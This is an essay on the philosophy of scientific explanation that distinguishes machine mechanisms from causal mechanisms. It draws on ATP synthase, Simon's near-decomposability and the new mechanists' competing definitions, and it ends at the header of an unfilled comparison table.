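# Causal Mechanisms and Machine Mechanisms: Two Senses of "Mechanism" in Scientific Explanation

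## What a mechanistic explanation is, and why the word is ambiguous

A mechanistic explanation is an account of how something comes about or how it works. Biologists give such explanations when they describe the mechanisms of muscle contraction, nerve firing or gene regulation. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists, including William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Stuart Glennan and Peter Machamer, have analysed scientific explanation in terms of mechanisms. People who study artificial neural networks have also adopted the word, and use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations.

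The word "mechanism" has at least two senses in this work. It can mean the inner workings of a machine-like system, such as the gears and springs of a watch. It can also mean the causes that bring something about, whether or not a machine-like system is involved.

In *The concept of mechanism in biology*, the philosopher of biology Nicholson (2012) illustrated the difference with two similar phrases that biologists use about a single enzyme. In "the rotary mechanism of ATP synthase", the word draws attention to the enzyme's engine-like structure. In "the mechanism of ATP synthesis", it refers to the sequence of steps by which cells produce ATP. Readers need some knowledge of biochemistry to see how much the meanings differ.

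### One enzyme and two mechanisms

ATP (adenosine triphosphate) carries energy from the breakdown of food to the work a cell does. It has three phosphate groups. Removing the outermost one makes energy available and leaves ADP (adenosine diphosphate). Cells constantly use energy to put a phosphate back on. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1997), announcing that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, estimated that a resting adult converts about half their body weight in ATP every day, and that the figure can reach almost a ton during hard work. ATP synthase turns most of the ADP back into ATP.

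The enzyme sits in a membrane (in animal cells, the inner membrane of the mitochondria). Hydrogen ions flow through the part of the enzyme inside the membrane and turn a disc of protein. A lopsided central shaft turns with the disc, inside a stationary ring of six protein subunits. As it turns, the shaft pushes three of the six through a cycle of shapes. In one shape a subunit takes in ADP and phosphate, in the next it binds them tightly while they join to form ATP, and then it opens and releases the ATP. Each full turn yields three molecules of ATP. The Academy compared the enzyme to a water-driven hammer minting coins, with the hydrogen ions as the waterfall. RCSB PDB's *Molecule of the Month*, an educational series on protein structures, compares it to two motors on a common axle, one of which forces the other to run as a generator. The engineering terms rotor, axle and stator each fit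 a part of the enzyme, and this arrangement of parts is the rotary mechanism.

The mechanism of ATP synthesis starts before the enzyme acts. A cell uses energy from food to pump hydrogen ions across the membrane, making them more concentrated on one side. The ions then flow back, which drives ADP and phosphate to join. Biochemists call this the chemiosmotic process. The enzyme is part of this sequence, but a person could describe it all without knowing that anything rotates.

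Biochemists were in roughly that position for some years. Peter Mitchell proposed the chemiosmotic hypothesis in 1961, but according to *An update of the chemiosmotic theory as suggested by possible proton currents*, his original scheme did not depict ATP synthase, and biochemists of the time attributed the synthesis of ATP to the membrane as a whole. Baykov (2020), in *Energy Coupling in Cation-Pumping Pyrophosphatase*, describes a dispute in the 1970s, after the hypothesis had gained credence, over how the difference in hydrogen ions drives the enzyme. Mitchell thought that the ions enter the site where ATP forms and take part in the reaction directly, whereas Paul Boyer thought that they pass on their energy indirectly, through changes in the enzyme's shape.

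Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in 1978 for what *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase* calls the "chemiosmotic mechanism of ATP synthesis". Boyer and John Walker won theirs in 1997 for working out the enzyme. Biochemists therefore had a prize-winning mechanism for ATP synthesis well before they had settled what kind of device carries it out.

Writers do not always use "mechanism" as neatly as Nicholson's two phrases suggest. In *Mechanism of ADP-Inhibited ATP Hydrolysis in Single Proton-Pumping FoF1-ATP Synthase*, "molecular mechanism of ATP synthesis" covers the rotating subunits as well as the chemistry. The Academy also honoured Boyer and Walker for the enzymatic mechanism "underlying the synthesis" of ATP. The phrases illustrate the two senses but do not reliably show which one a given writer intends.

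Nicholson counts three meanings of "mechanism" in biology altogether:

- Mechanicism is the doctrine that living things are machines, fully explicable from their parts and how these interact.
- A machine mechanism is the inner workings of a machine-like system.
- A causal mechanism is a step-by-step explanation of how a causal process gives rise to a phenomenon.

Nicholson defines a causal mechanism as a kind of explanation. This is disputed, since many of the new mechanists would say that the mechanism is the process itself.

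### What such an explanation contains

Every mechanism is supposed to explain some behaviour or outcome, which philosophers call the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the phenomenon fixes the mechanism's boundaries, because the mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. For example, the pumps that build up hydrogen ions are part of the mechanism if the phenomenon is how a cell gets usable energy from food, but not if it is only the conversion of a flow of those ions into ATP.

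The new mechanists have published many competing definitions of a mechanism, but nearly all of them mention parts, what the parts do, and how the parts and their activities are organized. Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a heap, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation illustrates this with a contrast from the philosopher William Wimsatt. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged, but a mantle clock keeps time only if its parts are in the right places and move in the right order. ATP synthase also depends on how its parts and their movements are organized.

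Wesley Salmon, whose work in the 1980s did much to bring causes back into the theory of explanation, distinguished etiological from constitutive explanations. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of a phenomenon. For example, a balloon expanded because the temperature rose. A constitutive explanation accounts for what a system does by the activities of its parts. The balloon expanded because the gas molecules inside now have more kinetic energy on average and so press harder on the rubber. Psychologists ask both kinds of question about memory. They ask the etiological question of how children come to be able to recall episodes from their lives, and the constitutive question of how a person who has that capacity encodes an episode.

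The distinction between constitutive and etiological explanations is different from the distinction between machine mechanisms and causal mechanisms. The balloon's expansion, for example, has a constitutive explanation, yet the gas is nothing like a machine. No molecule has a role of its own, and swapping two of them would not change how the balloon behaves. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, raises the same difficulty about fluids, whose molecules also seem exchangeable without any change in the overall flow, and asks whether a fluid should count as a mechanism. If it should, then someone can correctly explain a system's behaviour by its parts without having found a machine.

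The older rival to mechanistic explanation was explanation by law. On the covering-law model, which Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists developed in the mid-twentieth century, explaining an event means deriving it from laws and statements of the conditions that held. But one can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, or predict a storm from a falling barometer, without explaining the height or the storm.

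### Intervention as the test of a causal claim

A barometer reading does not explain a storm because barometers do not influence the weather. Pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm. An experiment like this is an intervention, a controlled change to one factor to see what else changes. Craver and several other new mechanists adopt James Woodward's theory of causation, which holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if intervening on the first can change the second.

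Two unusually clean interventions in the history of ATP research bear on different claims. André Jagendorf carried out the earlier one in 1966 on chloroplasts, the compartments of plant cells where photosynthesis takes place, which contain the same enzyme. According to *A Proton Gradient across the Thylakoid Membrane Drives ATP Synthesis*, a section of a Macmillan textbook, he soaked the chloroplasts for several hours in an acid solution at pH 4, then quickly mixed them with a solution at pH 8 that contained ADP and phosphate. The space enclosed by the inner membranes stayed acidic while the fluid around it did not, which briefly created a steep difference in hydrogen ions across the membranes, like the one light normally produces. As the difference disappeared, the chloroplasts made a burst of ATP in the dark.

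Jagendorf's result is strong evidence about what causes ATP synthesis, because it shows that a difference in hydrogen ion concentration is enough to drive it without light. But it shows almost nothing about how the enzyme is built, because the chloroplasts would have made ATP whether Mitchell or Boyer was right about the coupling. The two still disagreed about it a decade later.

Itoh and colleagues (2004) intervened on the device itself. They isolated the part of the enzyme that contains the ring and the shaft, fixed it to a glass surface and attached a magnetic bead to the shaft. They then used magnets to turn the shaft, which the flow of hydrogen ions turns in the cell. Turning it clockwise, the direction that *A mechano-chemiosmotic model for the coupling of electron and proton transfer* specifies, promoted the formation of ATP from ADP and phosphate.

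On its own, this is again a causal finding that turning the shaft produces ATP. It counts as evidence for a machine because of earlier work. Walker and colleagues had determined the structure of the ring and the shaft by crystallography. A group under Masasuke Yoshida had attached a fibre of the muscle protein actin to the shaft and watched it rotate under a microscope, faster when the surrounding liquid contained more ATP. From this work, researchers knew which part they were turning, where it sat, and that it moved while its neighbours stayed still. Without that knowledge, the magnet experiment would have shown only that something in the preparation responds to being twisted.

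Philosophers have also used interventions to try to determine which parts belong to a mechanism. Craver proposed that an investigator has good grounds for counting a part as a component if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Experiments on ATP synthase come close to meeting both conditions. Itoh and colleagues turned the shaft and got ATP, and Yoshida's group supplied ATP and saw the shaft turn, though with the enzyme running in reverse. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter have argued that Craver's proposal is incoherent, and other philosophers have offered different criteria for a part's relevance.

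### Mechanisms and models of them

The picture of ATP synthase in *Molecule of the Month* combines four structures that researchers determined separately, because no one had yet mapped the whole enzyme in atomic detail. The picture is a model, so unlike the enzyme itself, it can be incomplete or mistaken.

In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) illustrates the same difference with an example from nerve cells. A neuroscientist can correctly say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve. The neuroscientist can also correctly say that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations, explains it. But it would be confused to say that the ions and the equations explain it together, because only the ions produce the pulse.

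The word "mechanism" can refer to a thing in the world (the ontic reading) or to an explanatory model that investigators make (the epistemic reading). Nicholson defends the epistemic reading for causal mechanisms. Biologists choose where a causal account starts and stops, and they leave out most of the organism on which the process depends, so in Nicholson's view what they call the mechanism is an idealized description of real causal processes. The ontic reading is more natural for machine mechanisms, since ATP synthase, for example, is an object that experimenters can fix to a piece of glass.

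Philosophers use the same two labels, "ontic" and "epistemic", for a related dispute about explanations, which is easy to confuse with the one about mechanisms. Craver holds that, in one good sense of the word, an explanation is something in the world, and he quotes Salmon's remark that explanations exist "whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen reply that explaining is something people do with representations. Yet Bechtel also calls mechanisms "real systems in nature", so his view is epistemic about explanations but ontic about mechanisms. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, argues that talk of things in the world explaining other things is shorthand for something that doesn't require an ontic conception.

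Hochstein suspects that the dispute about explanations is mostly about terminology, since Craver separates mechanisms from descriptions of them as carefully as any critic does. That seems right, as both sides accept that a description of the action potential is bad if it gets the ions wrong. Nicholson's claim is harder to treat as a matter of terminology, because it concerns what biologists have found when they report a mechanism, and how much they set its boundaries themselves.

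For ATP synthase, researchers established the causal sequence and the machine separately and can say which evidence supports each. Most reports of a mechanism come with much less evidence. The new mechanists mostly deny that mechanisms have to be machines, but Lauren Ross, whose work Hochstein discusses, observes that biologists who use the word "mechanism" often suggest that a phenomenon resembles a car engine or a clock. Someone who reports finding a mechanism may therefore be claiming that the system is built like a machine, or only that they know some of its causes.

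## The machine sense of "mechanism"

"Mechanism" comes from the Latin *machina* and the Greek *mechane*, words for a machine or contrivance, and the machine sense remains close to that origin. Nicholson describes machine mechanisms as stable assemblies of interacting parts whose combined operation "results in predetermined outcomes". The works of a mechanical clock are the standard example. A frame holds the spring, the gears, the hands and the escapement (the catch that lets the gears advance one tooth at a time). Each part has a different function, and together they turn the hands at a steady rate.

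### The conditions

A system can meet some of the conditions for a machine mechanism and fail others, so it helps to list them separately:

- Stable structure: the parts keep their arrangement while the system works.
- Differentiated parts: the parts differ from one another in make-up or position.
- Distinct roles: each part contributes something different to the result.
- Predetermined results: the arrangement fixes what the system will do from given starting conditions.
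- Isolable parts: an investigator can learn what a part does by studying it away from the rest.

A machine must have a stable structure, distinct roles and predetermined results. It needs differentiation only in a weak sense, because a difference in position is enough. Machines typically have isolable parts, but something can be a machine without them.

A structure can be stable while its parts move. The gears of a clock turn and the shaft of ATP synthase spins, but each part keeps acting on the same neighbours. Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, describe a biological clock that lacks this kind of stability. Cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, keep track of the time of day with three proteins called KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. For part of the cycle, KaiA binds to KaiC and promotes the addition of phosphate groups to it. Then KaiB binds to KaiC, KaiA moves across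 to KaiB, and KaiC loses its phosphates. The proportions of KaiC in the different states correspond to the time of day. The cycle repeats regularly, but different parts interact at different stages, whereas a typewriter's parts keep the same connections throughout. On a strict reading of "stable structure", the bacterial clock is therefore a poor example of a machine.

Parts that differ usually have distinct roles, but not always. The stones in a heap may all differ in shape and colour, but these differences don't affect how their weights add up. Similar parts can also have distinct roles because of their positions. The cylinders of a car engine are practically identical, yet each fires at its own point in the cycle. In ATP synthase, the three subunits that make ATP are also alike and take turns.

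A machine's outcomes are "predetermined" in the sense that the arrangement of its parts determines them. No designer needs to have chosen them beforehand; otherwise ATP synthase, which evolved, would not qualify as a machine. Nicholson has argued elsewhere that a person who encounters a machine is justified in inferring an external creator. Levy, in *Molecular-biological machines*, replies that this inference would rest on the thing's fitness for a purpose, which is different from being machine-like. People can design something that has a purpose but no division of labour, such as a wall of sandbags to keep out a flood, in which every bag does the same job.

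Philosophers disagree most about isolation. Nicholson says that investigators can study machine mechanisms in isolation and can often take them apart into smaller ones. He distinguishes machines from organisms on this basis, arguing that one can break a machine into self-contained parts with clear outputs and lose no information, while the parts of an organism depend on one another to exist and operate. Levy left isolation out of his original 2014 account of machine-likeness but has since added a closely related condition. It seems right to treat isolation as typical of machines rather than essential, because some parts have a definite job that they can do only in place. A pendulum regulates a clock, but on its own it soon stops swinging, and nothing about it shows what it regulated. If isolation were essential, fewer biological systems would count as machines.

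### Mechanicism is a further claim

Nicholson breaks mechanicism, the doctrine that living things are machines, into four tenets:

1. Living and nonliving things are continuous, and organisms are machines, comparable to the ones people make.
2. The activities and interactions of the parts determine the whole organism, so biologists can work out all its properties from the bottom up.
3. Biologists should explain organisms by what they consist of and what acts on them (material and efficient causes), and never by purposes (final causes).
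4. Biologists should investigate and explain living systems by reducing them to something simpler.

The doctrine goes back to René Descartes, who in the seventeenth century compared the bodies of animals to clocks. Mechanicists in the eighteenth century compared organisms to steam engines, which burn fuel to do work, and those in the twentieth compared them to computers, which respond to their surroundings according to a program. The physiologist Jacques Loeb, whose 1912 manifesto was titled *The Mechanistic Conception of Life*, got sea urchin eggs to begin developing without sperm by changing the salts in the water around them. His experiment illustrates the fourth tenet, since he replaced a step that seemed special to living things with a chemical treatment. Jacques Monod, one of the founders of molecular biology, stated the first tenet explicitly: "the cell is indeed a machine". He also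 stressed that influence runs only from DNA to protein, which fits the idea that the parts determine the whole.

Early mechanicists needed a divine designer, because a machine such as a clock needs a maker. As late as 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that nobody could consistently hold the doctrine without an elaborate theory of how a deity had produced organisms. By then, most biologists relied instead on Darwin's theory of natural selection, which let them view organisms as machines without assuming a designer.

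Mechanicism is the view that organisms are themselves machine mechanisms, as well as containing them. A person can accept that ATP synthase is a machine mechanism and still reject mechanicism, just as a hospital contains many machines but would not normally be called one. Nicholson (2010), in *Organism and Mechanism*, grants that mechanicism has been useful in research but rejects it as a theory of the organism. *The machine-organism relation revisited* is more favorable to the comparison, arguing that organisms are not machines in general but may share enough features with them to justify scientists' use of the analogy.

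Finding one more rotary enzyme therefore supports mechanicism only weakly. A mechanicist has to show that the same kind of explanation works for the whole organism, including how it grows, repairs itself and makes its own parts.

### Why machine-likeness makes a system easier to explain

Nicholson points out that machines make compelling models because people designed them and so understand how they operate. Biologists have no blueprint for the natural systems they study, so whether they can work out how one operates depends a good deal on whether they can divide it into parts that make sense separately.

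The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many natural systems are built from stable sub-assemblies. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when the phone rings, Hora loses only the unit he is working on.

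Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time Tempus or Hora adds a part. Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99^1000, or roughly 4 times in 100,000. Hora finishes a sub-assembly with probability 0.99^10, or about 9 times in 10, though each watch takes 111 of them. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. That is about twice the correct figure, because Simon counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, most of which succeed and use ten. Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for every finished watch and Hora fewer than 1,200, a ratio of about 2,000.

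Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so the complex things we find will mostly consist of sub-assemblies. Critics have objected that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble components one after another. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, reply that Simon's point is about stability. If the parts of a system are largely independent, damaging or changing one leaves the others working. This is a good general reason to expect sub-assemblies in anything that survives disturbance, but it does not show that a particular system has them. Povich and Craver themselves mention regular networks of simple nodes, which have no groupings between the single node and the whole.

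Hora's watches have a property that Simon calls near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only in an aggregate way.

Simon gives the example of a perfectly insulated building in which good insulating walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at its own temperature after a few hours, and the whole building reaches a single temperature after a few days. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of r_ij form square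 blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is zero or very small. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer in each is enough to track the building's temperature.

This kind of independence also helps people find out how something works. Simon compared two safes, each with ten dials and 100 settings per dial. Opening the first requires trying whole combinations, which takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. In the second, each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, so the average falls to about 500.

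In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned such ideas into an account of how scientists discover mechanisms. They concentrated on two strategies, decomposition, which means dividing a system into parts or operations, and localization, which means assigning an operation to a part. Biochemists did both when they treated making ATP and pumping hydrogen ions as separate operations and assigned making ATP to one enzyme.

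Bechtel and Richardson made the analogy behind these strategies explicit. In a passage that Nicholson quotes, they say that mechanistic explanations treat systems as producing behaviour "in a manner analogous to that of machines developed through human technology". As Levy explains in *Three Kinds of New Mechanism*, they accepted that decomposition and localization can fail in biological systems when the components are spread out or hard to isolate, or when their roles depend too heavily on one another. Levy adds that the strategies appeal to us partly because people find it easier to follow explanations that go piece by piece and that they can picture.

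Localization requires more than the independence of parts that Simon described. The molecules of a rarefied gas hardly affect one another, and Simon treated such a gas as fully decomposable into its particles. By that standard, the gas is more decomposable than a clock, but nobody explains its pressure by assigning functions to its molecules.

Levy (2014), in *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition*, supplies the other half. For decomposition to succeed, a system has to be orderly, which Levy explains by differentiation among the parts and the importance of local relations between them. In a later chapter, *Causal Order and Kinds of Robustness*, Levy puts this as a definition. A system is orderly with respect to some behaviour to the extent that

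- distinct components play different roles in bringing the behaviour about, and
- they play those roles in virtue of their local relations to other components.

Levy's example of an orderly system is the ribosome, the large molecular complex that assembles proteins according to instructions copied from DNA. Each of its components must act at a particular time and place, and only on certain neighbours. Diffusing particles, by contrast, are nearly identical and move at random, and they spread out evenly because nothing in particular connects one with another.

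An aggregate is a system whose parts merely add up, the opposite extreme from a machine. *Aggregativity*, by Wimsatt, gives four conditions for a property of a whole to be the sum of its parts. Roughly, swapping or rearranging the parts leaves the property unchanged, adding or removing parts increases or decreases it in proportion, and taking the whole apart and putting it back together preserves it. Interactions between the parts, whether they help or hinder one another, also make no difference to it. The mass of a sandpile meets all four. Bechtel and Richardson expected decomposition and localization to explain little about true aggregates, and thought few interesting systems were of this kind.

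### Five cases

Most systems fall between the ribosome and the diffusing particles. The table gives rough grades to five of them, each for one behaviour.

| System and behaviour | Stable structure | Distinct roles | Predetermined result | Isolable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock keeping time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| ATP synthase making ATP | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the ion difference | Mostly |
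| Metabolic pathway breaking down glucose | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Gas in a box exerting pressure | No | No | Yes, on average | Yes |
| Computer sorting a list | Yes | Depends on the choice of parts | Yes, given the program and the list | Depends on the choice of parts |

ATP synthase fits the machine sense nearly as well as the clock does, and the magnet experiment by Itoh and colleagues showed that its ring and shaft work outside the cell. But the hydrogen ions that normally turn the shaft are interchangeable, and Levy and Bechtel point out that their relative concentration on the two sides of the membrane is what matters. A machine-like enzyme therefore runs on something much closer to an aggregate. A steam engine also has carefully arranged parts that are moved by many identical molecules, and Povich and Craver use steam engines to illustrate how mechanisms can rely on both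 kinds of relation.

Some philosophers doubt that anything so small can be a machine. Nicholson argues that cells, and especially the large molecules inside them, are subject to very different physical conditions from machines, so our intuitions about machines mislead us. Militello and Moreno (2018), in *Structural and Organisational Conditions for Being a Machine*, accept that the physics differs but find a common conceptual core that allows some molecular devices to count as machines. Under the conditions used here, small size is a problem only if it prevents the parts from keeping their arrangement or roles. The structural and magnetic experiments on ATP synthase are good evidence that its ring and shaft keep both.

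A metabolic pathway is a series of chemical reactions, each of which usually has its own enzyme. The enzymes' roles are at least as distinct as those of the parts in a clock. But there is often no frame to hold the enzymes in position, and the steps happen in order because the product of one reaction is the starting material of the next. The route can also change. Levy describes an example in the bacterium *E. coli*. When an enzyme fails in the pentose-phosphate pathway, one of the cell's routes for processing glucose, another route, the tricarboxylic acid cycle, becomes more active and compensates. The cell still breaks down its glucose, though the balance of a by-product called NADPH shifts.

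Unlike a clock with a broken gear, the enzyme pathway can reroute. Levy still counts the rerouting as orderly because it works through different components doing different things. The pathway therefore scores well on Levy's measure but less well on Nicholson's definition, which requires a stable assembly. The two differ mostly over whether a machine needs a fixed layout. A biologist can explain the pathway enzyme by enzyme without assuming a fixed layout, but someone who pictures it as an assembly line will not expect the route to change.

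The gas fails both conditions about organization. It does meet the condition of predetermined results, because anyone who knows its temperature, volume and quantity can predict its pressure accurately. It also meets the isolation condition, because a molecule on its own behaves much like a molecule in the box until it hits another. Predictable behaviour and independent parts are therefore poor evidence that a system is a machine.

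The computer is the hardest of the five to grade, although Nicholson lists it as the model machine of the twentieth century. Its processor, memory and power supply have obvious roles in running programs. They are less helpful for explaining how the computer sorts a list of names, because the roles of particular transistors keep changing. A memory cell may hold part of a name at one moment and part of a counter at the next, and the system may load the program into different cells tomorrow. The circuit that compares two names also does comparisons for every other program.

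The instructions in the program have distinct roles in sorting. One compares two names, another swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and a third sends the processor back to repeat the comparison. If these count as parts, the computer is very machine-like. One could object that an instruction is a pattern in the hardware's state and so is not a component like a gear. If that is right, the machine is only the hardware, and its parts explain how it carries out instructions in general but not why this list ends up in order. To explain the sorting, it seems better to count the instructions as parts and to say so explicitly.

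### Choosing the behaviour and the parts

How machine-like an object is also depends on which behaviour an investigator asks about. Levy notes that a ribosome makes proteins in an orderly way but gives off heat in a disorderly way. Similarly, a clock keeps time because of how its parts are arranged, but it would weigh the same if they were in a heap.

The choice of parts also matters. Simon thought it somewhat arbitrary where to stop dividing a system, since a biologist may treat a cell as a basic unit in one study and a protein or an amino acid in another. Wimsatt observes that a system may meet the conditions for an aggregate under one division into parts but not another. In a later paper, he warns that researchers are easily fooled, for instance when they find a division under which the parts simply add up and then assume the same holds for other divisions.

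Machine-likeness is still an empirical matter, because once someone has named the behaviour and the parts, an intervention can show whether the parts have distinct roles. Swapping two gears of different sizes will stop a clock or make it run at the wrong rate, but swapping two molecules of a pure gas changes nothing.

The more serious difficulty is that the right way to divide a system into parts may not be obvious. Wimsatt quotes the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can fully specify each part's properties by studying that part alone. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and may not be clearly separable, so it can be hard even to decide which subsystems are relevant. Wimsatt suggests that researchers may need to analyse evolved systems by dividing them into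 parts in several complementary ways.

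## The causal sense of "mechanism"

Biologists today speak of the mechanism of inheritance, cell death or evolution without suggesting that anything like gears is involved. Someone who uses the word in this causal sense claims to know something about the process behind a phenomenon, but does not claim that the system has a fixed layout or that its parts have separate functions.

### How the word came loose from machines

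According to Nicholson, the causal sense became common in biology only in the twentieth century. The philosopher Michael Ruse credits Charles Darwin with this change. Ruse argued in 2005 that once Darwin had removed the need for a divine designer, the machine became only a metaphor, which Darwin found useful for working out how barnacles and orchids function. Biologists could then apply the word "mechanism" much more widely, including to natural selection.

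The dates are a problem for this account. Ruse searched Darwin's works and found that Darwin never calls natural selection a mechanism and uses the word only for machine-like things. The geneticists Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane did not call it one either in their books of 1930 and 1932. Theodosius Dobzhansky did in 1937, which was 78 years after *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that the theory tries to give "the probable mechanism of the origin of the adaptations" of organisms.

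Nicholson's own explanation is that mechanicism defeated vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on a special principle such as a soul or a vital force. In 1925 the embryologist Joseph Needham described the situation as "the complete triumph of mechanistic biology". Once nearly all biologists assumed that organisms were machines, they no longer had to defend the comparison. They began to call any process a mechanism, confident that someone would eventually explain it as an engineer explains an engine. In time the word became a dead metaphor, like the "leg" of a table.

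Nicholson's best evidence comes from the physiologist J. S. Haldane, father of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In 1929 Haldane complained that physiologists still wrote about the "mechanisms" of reproduction, respiration and secretion, although perhaps few of them thought they had any real conception of these mechanisms. He called the usage "a mere matter of custom", and two years later "a mere empty formality". He also warned that it would mislead the public.

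Haldane's complaints fit Nicholson's account better than Ruse's. They show that physiologists, in whose field mechanicists had already had some of their greatest successes, were using "mechanism" loosely several years before Dobzhansky applied the word to natural selection. The complaints are weaker evidence about why the loose usage spread. Haldane did not say that the triumph of mechanicism had caused it, and as a prominent critic of mechanicism he had a reason to portray its vocabulary as empty. Darwin may also have contributed without using the word, since a theory can make a usage possible long before anyone adopts it. Counting physiologists' different uses of "mechanism" between 1860 and 1930 would be a better test than a few quotations.

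Biologists still talk about machines, but Nicholson observes that they now tend to call a machine-like protein complex a "machine" and use "mechanism" mostly for causes.

### The definitions compared

Philosophers started to define the word some decades later. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) searched for "mechanism" in the titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its subsidiary journals from 1992 to 1997 and got 597 hits. Yet they thought nobody had adequately analysed what mechanisms are. Several definitions appeared within a decade, each including some of the conditions for a machine and omitting others.

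In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces some behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". Nicholson points out that Glennan meant this to apply to "complex systems analogous to machines", and the definition keeps two of the machine conditions, predetermined results and isolable parts. The laws predetermine the result, at least if they are deterministic, and Glennan held that one should be able, in principle, to take a part out and consider its properties elsewhere. But the definition does not require the parts to keep a stable arrangement or to do different jobs. A gas in a box therefore seems to qualify as a mechanism, because it consists of separable particles that interact according to laws and together exert a pressure.

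Glennan used this definition to explain causation. On his view, one event causes another if a mechanism connects them. Critics call this circular, because the definition of a mechanism already mentions causal laws. Franklin-Hall observes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that most of the new mechanists do the opposite, using an account of causation to say how the parts of a mechanism are related.

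In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations", an idea he took from James Woodward. A generalization is change-relating if it says how one thing changes when another does, and invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes to make the change. For example, doubling the stretch of a spring doubles its pull. This generalization fails if someone stretches the spring too far, so it is not an exceptionless law. Schiemann (2019), in *Old and New Mechanistic Ontologies*, notes that the new wording meets the objection, which Machamer and colleagues had also raised, that some sciences have few laws. In molecular biology, for instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. On Glennan's revised definition, the arrangement of the parts predetermines the result only within limits.

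On Machamer and colleagues' definition, a mechanism consists of entities and activities that are "organized" so as to be "productive of regular changes", which lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes on a signal. The cell releases a neurotransmitter, which diffuses across a narrow gap, binds to receptors on the next cell and changes the voltage across its membrane. The neurotransmitter and the receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. They list activities separately because they think things cause changes only by doing something, so that, strictly speaking, pneumonia clears up because of what penicillin does rather than the penicillin itself.

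The other words in this definition matter too:

- "Organized" covers the location, structure and orientation of the entities, and the order, rate and duration of the activities. This is looser than a machine's stable structure, since two molecules can meet once and drift apart.
- "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. This is weaker than a predetermined result.
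- "Productive" means that each stage brings about the next. If the stages are A, B and C, a complete description says which activity leads from A to B and which from B to C. An arrow that nobody can explain is a gap.

Machamer and colleagues do not require isolable parts, and they warn readers not to think of mechanisms as exclusively "mechanical (push-pull) systems". One step in their own example is unlike a machine, because the neurotransmitter molecules are interchangeable and cross the gap between neurons by random motion. Their definition allows for this because diffusing counts as an activity.

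Woodward's own definition, also from 2002, sets conditions for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe organized parts, give an invariant generalization for each, and show how the output would vary if the inputs or the parts changed. It must also be possible to change the generalization for one part without changing those for the other parts, a requirement philosophers call modularity. Modularity resembles isolation but is easier to meet. A clock's pendulum does not meet the isolation condition, but it is modular, because a clockmaker can lengthen it in place and the gears will still turn in the same ratios.

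Some living systems may not be modular. When an enzyme fails in *E. coli* and another route for processing glucose takes over, the second route may speed up only because more starting material reaches it. Its enzymes then follow the same rules as before, and the system is modular. But if the cell responds by changing how those enzymes work, a change to one part has altered the rule for another, and the system is not modular. A modeller could restore modularity by treating the cell's regulation of its enzymes as a separate part, though the model would have to cover more of the cell.

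William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 2005 definition is probably the closest to the machine sense. They define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations and their organization, and they describe its functioning as "orchestrated". They leave out laws, regularity and isolation. The word "function" makes the definition awkward outside biology and engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the greenhouse effect as a mechanism in which sunlight warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation and certain gases absorb it, but trapping heat is not the atmosphere's function in the way that pumping blood is the heart's.

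Glennan and others later proposed a "minimal" definition to capture what these accounts have in common, and many of the new mechanists have adopted it. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible" for it. This definition doesn't require regularity, so a mechanism may work only once, as when a dropped match, dry leaves and a gust of wind start a particular fire. It also doesn't require function or modularity, so it allows any degree of near-decomposability. Mechanisms in this sense can involve chance, run in cycles, and have components spread across a system. "Responsible" is vague enough to cover both producing an outcome, as an infection produces a fever, and underlying what a system does, as the movements of gears underlie a clock's timekeeping.

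| Definition | Stable structure | Distinct roles | Predetermined results | Isolable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
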